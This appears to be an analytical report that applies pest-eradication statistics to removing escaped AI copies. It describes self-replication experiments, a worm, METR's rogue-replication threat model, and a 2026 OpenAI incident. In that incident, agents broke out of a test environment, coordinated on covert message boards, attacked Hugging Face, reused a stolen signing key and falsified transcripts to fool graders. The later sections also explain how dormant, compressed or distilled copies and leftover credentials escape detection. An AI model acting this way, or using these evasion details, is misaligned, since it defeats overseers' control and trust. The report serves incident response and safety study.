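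The original rapid eradication assessment model was built to estimate how well a grid of devices would detect surviving rodents that could be anywhere in the 1,872 hectares. Kim and colleagues adapted it for a rat that arrives at a known place, so devices near that place contribute more to surveillance sensitivity (SSe), the chance that the whole search would find the rat.

The same devices and empty traps give much stronger evidence of absence when people know where the rat came ashore. In a simplified example, a search has a 90% chance of detecting a rat that lives within a 100-hectare block around the landing place, and the island's sparse permanent network has a 10% chance of detecting one anywhere else. If the rat is equally likely to be anywhere on the island, SSe is only 0.14. If there is an 80% chance that it stayed in the block, SSe is 0.74.

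That advantage shrinks as the rat moves. If the chance that it is still in the block drops to 40%, SSe falls to 0.42. The radio-collared Norway rat described earlier explored a whole island and then swam to another, so a manager who hears of an arrival two months late should not assume the rat is still near the beach. A dog can search well beyond the block, which may be one reason a detection dog improved the estimate for Great Mercury more than the extra devices did.

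Finding one newcomer can also be expensive. RNZ's *Lone Motutapu Island rat declared dead after long hunt* describes a five-month search for a single Norway rat on another pest-free New Zealand island. The search cost about NZ$50,000, not counting staff hours.

### Lord Howe Island: survivors mistaken for newcomers

Lord Howe Island, a forested Australian island of 1,455 hectares with about 445 residents, had mice and black rats. Crews baited it from May to November 2019 and found no mice after June and no sign of rats after October. *Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project* (Nixon and Harper, 2025) describes how staff then assumed the rats had gone and concentrated their detection devices near the jetty and the airport, where new rats would arrive. This was a sensible guard against newcomers, but a survivor was more likely to be somewhere else.

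On 14 April 2021, a resident reported a possible rat in the northern part of the settlement. Within a day, staff had found and killed a pregnant female and a young male. Over the following weeks, they found nests up to 800 metres away. The island's biosecurity staff believed the rats were survivors, while managers and expert advisers thought they were newcomers. Each group favoured the explanation in which its own work had succeeded, but the managers also argued, reasonably, that survivors should have been noticed sooner.

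Researchers at the Australian Museum settled the question a few months later by comparing the rats' DNA with DNA collected before the baiting. The rats descended from the original population, which had shrunk to perhaps as few as two animals. Nixon and Harper conclude that the 2019 programme "cannot be called an eradication success".

Rats took so long to reappear because they started breeding later than anyone expected. At a normal rate of increase, two survivors would have become at least 2,800 rats by April 2021, but the actual population was about 100. The rats' ages suggested that breeding had started only around September 2020. Nixon and Harper suggest three possible reasons for the delay: the two survivors took a year to find each other, they were siblings and at first avoided mating, or a non-lethal dose of poison had reduced their fertility. The first female caught was old and heavy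 but had only four embryos, two of them apparently dead, which fits the third explanation.

The response lasted until November and used about 3,000 devices and several dog teams. Rats chewed wax tags only five times in 39,583 checks and never left prints in the tracking tunnels. Traps caught about eight of the 96 rats that crews accounted for, and cameras recorded rats sniffing at baited traps and walking away. The rats had plenty of natural food and mostly ignored the poison pellets until staff added avocado. Dogs were the most reliable method, finding an estimated 75–85% of rats. The last fresh carcass turned up on 2 August, and another 5 to 15 poisoned rats probably died where nobody found them.

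Two years later, staff checked the whole island again. In July 2023, they set up 32 grids of devices and cameras, mostly in the forest, and dogs searched 296 properties and more than 220 kilometres of tracks. Nobody found any sign of rodents, and the permanent network had recorded none in the previous two years. Nixon and Harper put the modelled chance of this network detecting a single rat within ten weeks at over 99% in one passage and over 90% in another. With a prior of 0.5, ten weeks without a detection would give a PoA of 0.99 or 0.91. The model used data from the 2021 response, when dozens of rats were alive, so it may overstate the chance of detecting a lone survivor. However, the two years without a detection, the dog searches and the recovery of native species make a breeding population very unlikely.

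The Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project's *Lessons Learned* describes rodents as "almost certainly no longer present". By September 2026, news coverage had dropped the qualifier. Scimex's *Lord Howe Island plants likely to recover now feral rats are gone* (2026) gives 2023 as the year of eradication, but the last known rat died in 2021, and 2023 was the year of the check.

The usual two-year wait would probably have prevented a false declaration, since the rats appeared after 18 months, but Nixon and Harper think up to five years of intensive surveillance would be more realistic. They also say early planning probably underestimated the cost of watching for rats permanently. Inspectors still find biosecurity risks on about a third of the supply ship's arrivals, compared with about one in 1,100 commercial flights, so the jetty needs the closest watch. But there are also devices and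 cameras elsewhere on the island, and dog teams regularly search the settlement.

### Clearing a large region zone by zone

Crews eradicated nutria from the Delmarva Peninsula, but they could not trap or search all 1.7 million hectares at once. Programmes of this size work in two stages. In Stage I, crews clear one zone, search it until they are reasonably confident that it is free of the pest, and move on to the next. In Stage II, cheap surveillance continues in the finished zones to catch mistakes and build confidence that the whole region is free.

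Stage II is necessary because the risks add up across zones. In the earlier example of ten zones, each with a PoA of 0.95, the PoA for the whole region is 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60. Reaching 0.95 for the region through Stage I alone would require a PoA of about 0.995 in every zone. With a prior of 0.9, the SSe required in each zone would rise from 0.53 to 0.95. It is usually cheaper to accept some doubt about each zone and keep watching all of them.

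Slaughterhouse inspectors provide much of this surveillance for New Zealand's tuberculosis programme, because infected cattle can be a sign of infected possums nearby. On the Delmarva, hunters, anglers, hikers and landowners provided it. About half of the nutria that crews removed were on private land, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service credits more than 700 landowners with taking part. Somebody has to publicise the programme and check each sighting, but public reports cover far more ground than staff can.

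Anderson and colleagues divided the peninsula into four zones. By the time of their analysis, staff were searching mainly in Blackwater, where they had caught the last nutria, and relying on public reports in the other three. The table shows the model's forecasts for 2022. An occupied cell is one hectare containing the centre of a surviving group's home range.

| Zone | Last nutria seen | Occupied cells assumed if any survived | Chance of detection in 2022 |
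|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwater | 2015 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Eastern shore of Virginia | 2012 | 11 | 0.33 |
| Maryland | 2007 | 16 | 0.40 |
| Delaware | 2005 | 18 | 0.43 |

Delaware's figure of 0.43 depends on assuming that any survivors had been spreading since 2005, because any one occupied cell has only a 3% chance per year of producing a public report.

### Survivors that breed become easier to find

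If survivors breed and spread, each year of surveillance has more animals to detect. While food and space are plentiful, the number of occupied cells grows roughly exponentially:

Occupied cells after t years = P₀ × e^(rt)

Here P₀ is the starting number and r is the annual growth rate. If s is the average chance of detecting the animals in one occupied cell, the chance of detecting them somewhere in the zone is:

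Zone sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s)^(occupied cells)

With s at 0.03, one occupied cell gives a 3% chance of detection. If the number of occupied cells doubles every year (an r of about 0.69), there are 32 after five years, and the chance rises to 62% with the same search effort.

Anderson and colleagues used a slower rate, adding one occupied cell per year, because a few survivors might struggle on the peninsula. It is near the northern limit of where nutria can live, and the animals huddle in large groups to survive the cold. The rate is still cautious for an animal that can have several litters a year. Even this slow growth raised the modelled chance of detection in Blackwater from 0.43 in 2016 to 0.90 in 2022, with roughly the same search effort each year. Changing the growth rate affected the date of declaration more than changing the rate of public reporting did. Leaving out public reports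 would have delayed the declaration by only six months.

The next table applies the same reasoning to the ten zones. It gives the PoA for the whole region if no reports come in, assuming that any survivors start in one cell and that the public has a 3% chance per year of reporting each occupied cell.

| Years without a report | Survivors never spread | One more cell each year | Cells double each year |
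|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.89 | >0.99 |
| 13 | 0.69 | 0.96 | >0.99 |

The probability of absence passes 0.95 after seven years if the number of cells occupied by survivors doubles each year, after 13 years if survivors spread by one cell a year, and after 84 years if they never spread. The gain from waiting therefore depends almost entirely on how fast survivors breed, which nobody can observe.

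On Lord Howe, the rats that survived the baiting started breeding about a year late and were still few in early 2021. A manager who assumed they had been breeding normally would have expected more than a thousand by then. Because that many rats could hardly have gone unnoticed, the manager would have wrongly taken the lack of sightings to mean that none had survived. A cautious manager should therefore also calculate PoA assuming no growth, and report both figures.

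Most animals can't persist for decades without breeding. A lone rat that never breeds soon dies, which leaves the island clear. Dormant seeds are harder to deal with because they can last for years without multiplying, so a survey for growing plants is no more likely to find them in the fifth year than in the first.

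## What would have to be found after AI copies escape

Weed crews look for plants and seeds. After an AI model escapes, responders have to look for four things: running instances, dormant copies (stored weights that nobody is running), altered copies, and residue, meaning the accounts, passwords, code and notes that could let a later agent regain access. Each leaves different traces, so finding no running instances is little evidence that the other three are gone.

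### What each target leaves to detect

Running instances are the easiest to find because they constantly occupy processors and memory, and they send network traffic whenever they use a tool or contact another copy. Somebody also has to pay for any rented machines. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran models on hardware that rents for between $1 and $8 an hour, so running a model continuously on even the cheapest hardware costs at least $700 a month. A copy on a hijacked computer leaves no payments to trace, although the owner may notice that the machine is unusually busy.

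A dormant copy is a file that does nothing until a person, a scheduled program or another agent starts it. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied takes up about 119 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Storing it costs almost nothing, and it sends no traffic, so searchers can find it only by examining the disk that holds it. A survey for active copies would miss it, just as a survey for growing plants misses seeds in the soil. Seeds eventually die, but a file lasts as long as somebody maintains the storage.

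The best chance of detecting a dormant copy usually comes earlier, while the file is crossing a network. A 119-gigabyte file takes about 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. If nobody recorded that traffic, responders may have no clue that the copy exists.

The simplest way to search a disk is to compute a short digital fingerprint of each file and compare it with the original's, but this would miss altered copies because changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint. Fine-tuning, a further round of training, changes many of the numbers slightly. It can also remove a model's safety training, as Air and colleagues point out, so the altered copy may be more dangerous than the original. Compression stores each number less precisely. A model with 26 billion numbers takes 52 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 13 gigabytes at four bits each. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns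 Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that researchers compressed models this way and split the work among several devices, so a searcher might find only a fragment on any one of them.

An investigator who has both files can often recognise a fine-tuned or compressed copy, because most of its numbers stay close to the original's. Comparing numbers does not work if somebody has trained a different model to imitate the original's outputs, which is called distillation. The imitation can have a different size and design, and none of its numbers need match. The investigator would have to compare how the two models behave, which is weaker evidence because models trained on similar text often behave alike. Distillation usually requires a large number of outputs, and the developer's logs may show somebody collecting them if the original was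 still running on the developer's servers.

Residue is the most varied target. It might be a stolen password that still works, an account the agent opened, or a scheduled job that downloads a program every night. Many look like things employees create every day, and no single test identifies them all. Responders can search thoroughly for residue only on machines they know the agent reached.

### What must be absent

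What counts as "removed" depends on what got out. The table compares three cases: a breakout, in which the weights stay with the developer; an escape of private weights; and an agent built on weights that anyone may download.

| | Breakout | Escape of private weights | Agent using public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instances | None still acting without permission | None outside the developer's control | None running or acting without permission |
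| Dormant copies | Evidence that no weights left | None | Impossible to require |
| Altered copies | Evidence that no weights left | None made from the weights | Impossible to require |
| Residue | None that gives access | None that gives access | None that gives access |

After private weights escape, all four targets must be absent. A developer who has shown only that no instance is running can say that the activity has stopped, but one stored file could restart it. Residue must be removed even if no copies remain, because eradication includes preventing return, and a working password would make return easy for the next agent.

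Responders should define what counts as a copy before they search, including whether a distilled imitation does, as epidemiologists define what counts as a case. Even if no copy of the weights remained, an imitation could be running on a hundred servers. Most people who heard that the model had been removed would assume that no imitations were running either, so a careful announcement would address imitations separately.

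### When anyone can download the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, and every download creates a copy that the developer cannot recall. Deleting such a model from a hijacked machine achieves little if an agent can download it again. In a minority of the successful runs that Air and colleagues observed, the agent downloaded the same model from Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models, although nobody had suggested this. In most, it sent the weights from the machine it was already using.

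Responders cannot eradicate a public model. One of Bomford and O'Brien's conditions for eradication was that nothing arrives from outside, but copies of a public model are always legally available from outside. Responders can at most remove a particular set of unauthorised agents, along with their residue, from a stated set of machines.

Public weights also make the agents harder to identify. Finding private weights on a stranger's disk would prove that a copy had escaped, but finding public weights there would not, since the owner may have downloaded them for work. DNA separated survivors from newcomers on Lord Howe Island, but weights can't, because every unaltered copy is identical. Investigators would have to rely on an agent's instructions, notes and credentials. If a new agent used a password that only the first one had stolen, it would probably be a survivor or have got the password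 from one.

Responders also lack the developer's logs, which would have been the nearest thing to a complete list of places to search. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that when attackers used the best commercial models, the provider recorded everything, so discovery would expose their methods and targets. In Saxe's view, GLM-5.2, a capable public model from the Chinese company Z.ai, let attackers avoid that logging.

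### How well models can copy themselves

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, prompted AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and run the copy there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a query. The team made more than 1,000 runs, using commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI and several public Qwen models.

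Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which GPT-5.4 did more than half the time. With only 36 runs for each Claude model, the true rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6, but these ranges are too far apart for chance to explain the rise.

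Even the older model, Opus 4, took control of the server in all 36 runs, though it then usually failed to get a copy working. Many of the failed runs still left weights behind, which matters to anyone planning a clean-up.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the server | Weights reached the server | Working copy | Weights but no working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
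| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 | 6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 11 |

Across these four models, weights reached 102 servers, and on 49 of them no copy ever answered a query. A responder who tested only for working models would have missed almost half of the servers that held weights. Some of the 49 were running a program that failed to respond, which a closer inspection would have found, but others held only the files. Agents also took control of another 34 servers, most from the Opus 4 runs, but no weights reached them. In a real incident, all of these servers would need cleaning.

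The team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers stopped it after the third copy. One chain shows that this can happen, but not how often. In a separate series with a larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The servers had different weaknesses, so the drop may not mean that later copies were less capable.

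### Infected machines that hold no weights

Every successful Palisade run put weights on a new machine, so a search for weights would have found every working copy. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that such a search would only partly find. A team led from the University of Toronto built it as a demonstration. The worm runs a public model on any hijacked machine with a suitable graphics processor. Hijacked machines without one, such as printers or industrial controllers, carry only the agent's program and send their queries to the model on a stronger machine.

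The team released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, which they had given common real-world security weaknesses, and left it alone for seven days each time. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network, and copies of copies reached as many as seven generations. The worm can run the model on several machines at once, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. Clearing the strong machines would leave the program on the weak ones without a model, but it might resume if it could reach another.

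Patching may not keep such a worm out. An ordinary worm carries a fixed list of attacks, so owners can stop it by fixing the flaws on the list. Guan and colleagues' worm read public security notices and exploited three flaws that became known only after its model's training ended. Fixing every flaw that an agent used therefore removes only part of the risk that it will return.

The team sensibly left out features that would have helped the worm hide, and did not instruct it to cover its tracks. As a result, a detection probability measured on this worm would be too high for worms that do hide, just as one measured on bold rats would be too high for wary rats.

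A copy can be even smaller. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, points out that agents built with frameworks such as OpenClaw consist of text files totalling about 50 kilobytes. That is less than a two-millionth of the size of the 119-gigabyte model, and nobody would notice the transfer. One commenter on the essay expects early agents of this kind to use commercial models over the internet and later ones to run public models themselves. The provider of a commercial model could cut off an agent if it could tell the agent's account from those of legitimate customers, but the text files would remain and could be used with another model.

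### Slow copies on cheap devices

The Palisade and Toronto studies both needed at least some machines with powerful graphics processors, which are expensive and usually have attentive owners. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, examined whether a model could replicate without such machines.

The first was a test of hardware. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the researchers split Gemma 4, a public Google model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. No box had enough memory to hold the model alone, but together they could run it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, puts the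 speed at less than half a token (a word or part of one) per second. At that rate, a plan of 1,000 tokens would take more than half an hour to write.

The other part tested spreading on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Starting from one of them, GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 is larger than the models that might run on cheap devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. The experiments therefore showed a small model running on cheap hardware and a larger one spreading through a simulation, but no model doing both. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

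They estimate that the number of infected devices would double every few days. If it doubled every three days and vulnerable devices never ran short, one infected device would become two million in 63 days. If responders then cleaned 99.9% of them, the remaining 2,000 would grow back to two million in 30 days. Even if responders missed only one device, the number would return to two million in about two months. Culled goat populations recover in the same way, but much more slowly. A large reduction would therefore achieve little unless somebody also fixed the devices' security.

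Even a hijacked network of two million devices would have little computing power. Stanciuc reports that such a network, similar to an existing one called Kimwolf, would be equivalent to about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Air and colleagues used two of those chips to run their largest model, so the network would match about 20 two-chip servers. Its persistence would be a bigger problem than its computing power, at least until the AI reached better hardware.

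In one experiment, when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model on a new device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If responders deleted every copy but missed the notes, the notes would still help the next agent.

### How realistic the experiments are

Critics object mainly that the researchers made the tests too easy. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, called Anthropic's experiment "engineered to succeed". Nolan reports three of his complaints: the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. These complaints are fair, and they are strong reasons not to use the four successes in five trials as an estimate of what would happen on real devices. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across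 smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the experiments did not show a model copying itself through commercial data centres.

Palisade's servers were easy targets too. Each had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and the instructions told the agent which server to attack. On the open internet, an agent would first have to find machines that were reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test whether an agent could do it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator that Palisade uses to extrapolate from its results to the real world. The simulator's forecasts assume that agents would hack real machines as effectively as the test servers, which the experiment did not test.

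The experiments also tested whether agents could copy themselves, not whether they would choose to, since every agent was following instructions. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests by the end of 2025. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about models acting on their own. If they are right, clean-ups become harder in one respect, because a criminal who released a worm would probably have kept a copy offline, and no search of the infected machines could rule that out.

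Another objection is that the model controlling the attack often ran elsewhere. In Palisade's tests, Claude and GPT ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. The 81% is therefore the rate at which Opus 4.6 installed another developer's public model, not evidence that it could copy itself. Anthropic could have stopped the attacker by closing one account, but the Qwen copies would have kept running. In separate runs, Qwen models did copy their own weights, at rates of up to 33%.

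Finally, weights are large, so sending them is conspicuous. Stanciuc mentions that internet providers could detect big transfers between household devices that do not normally communicate. This helps more on a home network, where a television box has no reason to send 13 gigabytes to an oven in another house, than in a data centre, where engineers move models around all day. Air and colleagues add that their agents used four different transfer methods and set up each copy differently, which makes it hard to write a rule that catches them all. Detection also requires somebody to be watching during the transfer or to have kept the logs. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while organisations take a median of ten days to notice an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant.

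### Whether anyone could shut down hidden copies

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considered agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. It concluded that shutting them all down would be impractical if they ran on many hidden clusters of computers. Finding one cluster might not lead investigators to the others, because each could have its own accounts and security habits. If responders had a 90% chance of finding each of 50 such clusters, they would have only about a 0.5% chance of finding all of them.

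At the time, this was an argument about future models. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues used a set of tasks called RepliBench to test five leading models on the separate skills that replication requires. They found that none was a credible threat, but the models had many of the skills and were improving quickly. A year later, Air and colleagues got models to complete the whole sequence, though only against easy targets.

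Hiding has also become easier. An agent that rents computers has to earn money and leaves payments that can be traced, but the Toronto worm ran entirely on hijacked machines. An agent also does not have to steal a developer's private weights if a public model is good enough. Both changes support METR's conclusion. But the television boxes were slow, which suggests that a cluster of cheap devices, though hard to find, would not be very capable.

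Company policy moved in the opposite direction from the evidence. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a model's release.

Agents have since acted together without permission outside an experiment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face over several days. This was a breakout, not a full escape, so METR's prediction about hidden clusters remains untested. But the responders still had to work out which agents had taken part, which machines they had reached and what they had left there.

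## What AI laboratories' clean-ups found and missed in 2026

OpenAI's responders shut agents out of one of the company's research systems on 5 July 2026, but by 8 July agents were using the rebuilt system to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, mostly explains how the agents got out and what the company has changed since. It also records when responders removed accounts, workloads and copies of the model, and what they found afterwards.

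The incident happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can break into software. OpenAI ran the test in isolated environments without direct internet access. Agents could install the programs they needed from Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted. Agents from separate runs used the store to leave one another messages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Most were instances of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few were instances of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a breakout from the test environment, but as far as anyone has reported, the models themselves kept running on OpenAI's computers.

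| July 2026 | What responders did | What seemed to be gone | What turned up later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Took the package store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the store | Agents' administrator access | Agents on the internet by 8 July and administrators again by 13 July |
| 20 July | Ended six agent-made workloads, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 agent-made administrator accounts | Agents' footholds in the research systems | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |
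| 23 July | Reported that all workloads of the main model's family had shut down | Running instances of that family | Another checkpoint, on 29 July |

### The rebuild of 6 July

Responders found signs of the agents by chance. The package store had crashed late on 4 July under the volume of the agents' activity, and staff restoring it the next day found an unauthorised user account and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. About five hours after opening the incident, they had a rebuilt store running with the known flaw blocked. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

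There was little evidence that this had worked. OpenAI's list of events includes three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store. Early on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuild, agents got through by another route. The three failures suggested that an old route was closed, but they were not evidence about routes that nobody had thought to check.

The rebuild also erased the agents' message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team had noticed an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, staff answering a different alert worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were exchanging messages through the store, and the on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. But the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or its significance, so they had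 no reason to watch for its return. Agents had set up a new one by the afternoon of 8 July.

These agents were new instances, so they count as newcomers rather than survivors. But OpenAI had trained their model during the weeks when the earlier board and route to the internet were open. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the use of improvised channels. Responders had cleaned the store but left in service a model that had learnt to misuse it, and the next round of tests launched tens of thousands of agents.

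### Eleven days without an alarm

OpenAI did not detect the new activity until 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had found the intruders in its own systems, cut them off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. On 17 July, still unaware that its own agents were responsible, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. If OpenAI's monitoring could miss that many, it would probably have missed a single quiet one, so the lack of alarms after 6 July was almost no evidence that the first clean-up had succeeded.

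OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, known as chain of thought. It reports that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the result may overstate how well they would detect other kinds.

### What earlier agents had left behind

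On 19 July, agents running a different research model regained administrator access to the package store, using material that earlier agents had left in a part of the store that anyone could read without logging in. The material included a stolen signing key, which the store used to mark administrators' passes as genuine. Anyone with the key could make a new pass at any time, so deleting one account would not have locked them out.

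This is the clearest known case of residue having the effect a surviving copy might have had. The second model did not have to repeat the original theft, even if the first was no longer running. If OpenAI had deleted every instance of the first model on 14 July and left the store alone, the key would still have worked.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a cloud service and created another administrator account. OpenAI's list of events also includes the deletion of some agent-made workloads and storage volumes at 17:11, without identifying who deleted them. If the agents did, some of the evidence was gone before the clean-up began.

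### What the removal counts can show

Responders removed 22 administrator accounts and 311 repositories, but these counts, like a trapper's catch, don't show what share of the total was removed. It is easier to be confident about the accounts, because a system normally keeps a list of its administrators, and staff can go through it and ask who created each one. This is closer to a census than to trapping, provided that nobody with administrator access has altered the list.

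The report is more cautious about machines. It says responders wiped and reinstalled the "known" compromised machines and removed "known" footholds. They then started rebuilding the whole compromised cluster, its database and its storage, and later removed the package store from that research environment. Rebuilding is stronger evidence of removal than any of the counts, because it does not require finding every foothold first. For example, it would have dealt with year-long access passes that agents had obtained from the store on 9 July.

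Rebuilding a system does not disable secrets that work elsewhere, and the report does not include how many of the 956 secrets OpenAI replaced. Rebuilding also cannot clear other companies' systems. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the attack, one as a relay and another to store data, and a few more accounts during other tests. Agents had also posted material to public text-sharing websites. OpenAI could remove the public files it knew about and notify the services' owners, but had to rely on them to search the rest of those services.

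### A checkpoint still running

By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all workloads involving the main model's family had shut down, and it had locked down the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. The report does not explain what was left to stop. The later shutdown may have covered more models, or the earlier reports may have been incomplete.

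On 28 July, OpenAI said publicly that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted access to it. On 29 July, staff shut down another checkpoint they had only just identified from the same family. The statement may have been accurate about the prototype, but most readers would have taken it to mean that no version of the model was still running.

OpenAI describes this checkpoint as "low-traffic" but does not say how staff found it, how long it had been running or who was using it. Low traffic could explain why they missed it, since people looking for activity find the busiest workloads first, just as trappers catch the boldest rats first. Staff could have found the checkpoint, however little it was doing, from an inventory of every saved copy and every machine that had loaded one. OpenAI probably had no complete inventory, because it took six more days to find the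 checkpoint on computers it controlled and could search freely.

### Whether any weights left the company

OpenAI's report says that staff moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the "available copies" from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys. These steps secure the copies that OpenAI knew about, but they do not test whether another copy exists elsewhere. The report does not say whether any weights left the company.

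There are reasons to think that no stolen copy of the weights exists. The agents were trying to pass a test, and stealing weights would not obviously have helped. The main model was also comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its weights would have made a very large file. But on 12 July, a week before the alert that began the investigation, agents moved a 731-megabyte file into OpenAI's test environment through the package store. OpenAI says it has since introduced detection of unusually large transfers, which suggests that coverage in July was poorer. The case against an escape therefore rests mainly on the agents' motives. A published search of network records for outgoing transfers would be much better evidence.

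### The outside review

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail from OpenAI, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

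OpenAI let two staff from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, visit three times for a total of six days. Their review nominally covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from the week of 7–13 July. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The review did not cover the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's investigation, its plans for repair, or anything that happened on its systems after 13 July. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week, but it did not test whether OpenAI had removed everything. OpenAI says that external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but it does not say whether these included the removals.

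The reviewers measured how complete their own evidence was, which few people searching for rogue agents have done. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts (records of what each agent thought and did), which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of known steps in the attack. They drew messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They could trace three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

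OpenAI's third search was simpler. It picked out any agent that had touched the main board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The reviewers could now trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had written them, and they estimated that they had found just over 90% of the activity. The test works like releasing tagged animals before a survey, since each message shows that an agent was there.

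The difference matters most for rare events. A set containing 30% of the activity would almost certainly include an example of something 200 agents had done, but it would have only about a 30% chance of including the single time one agent had hidden a password.

The transcripts were too long for the reviewers to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though instances of that model had joined the attack. METR says that the model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and that the method was not robust to deliberate deception. Online critics made the same objection more harshly. OpenAI had locked away the main model, which was right for containment but meant that the reviewers could not question it and nobody outside the company could test how it would behave.

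### Falsified records

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false records of the agents' actions. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, the transcript showed an agent running a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the output was "SPOOFTEST" and appeared immediately.

The agents were trying to deceive an automated grader, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task honestly. METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people. All the false records it found were small, obvious experiments, and setting up the falsification left traces in the transcript. But METR's search missed some false records, including one by the agent that had founded the main board, and METR could not rule out subtler cases.

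The reviewers found the technique only on their third visit. If false records were as common in the earlier set of 285 transcripts, about 20 of those transcripts contained them, and a sweep for deception missed them.

OpenAI's account is more reassuring. It says that agents tried to erase or tamper with their records, but that none of the attempts OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR says that agents altered the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a separate log, or if OpenAI means that the false entries changed no grade or alert. Neither report settles this. The two reports came out on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's before publication.

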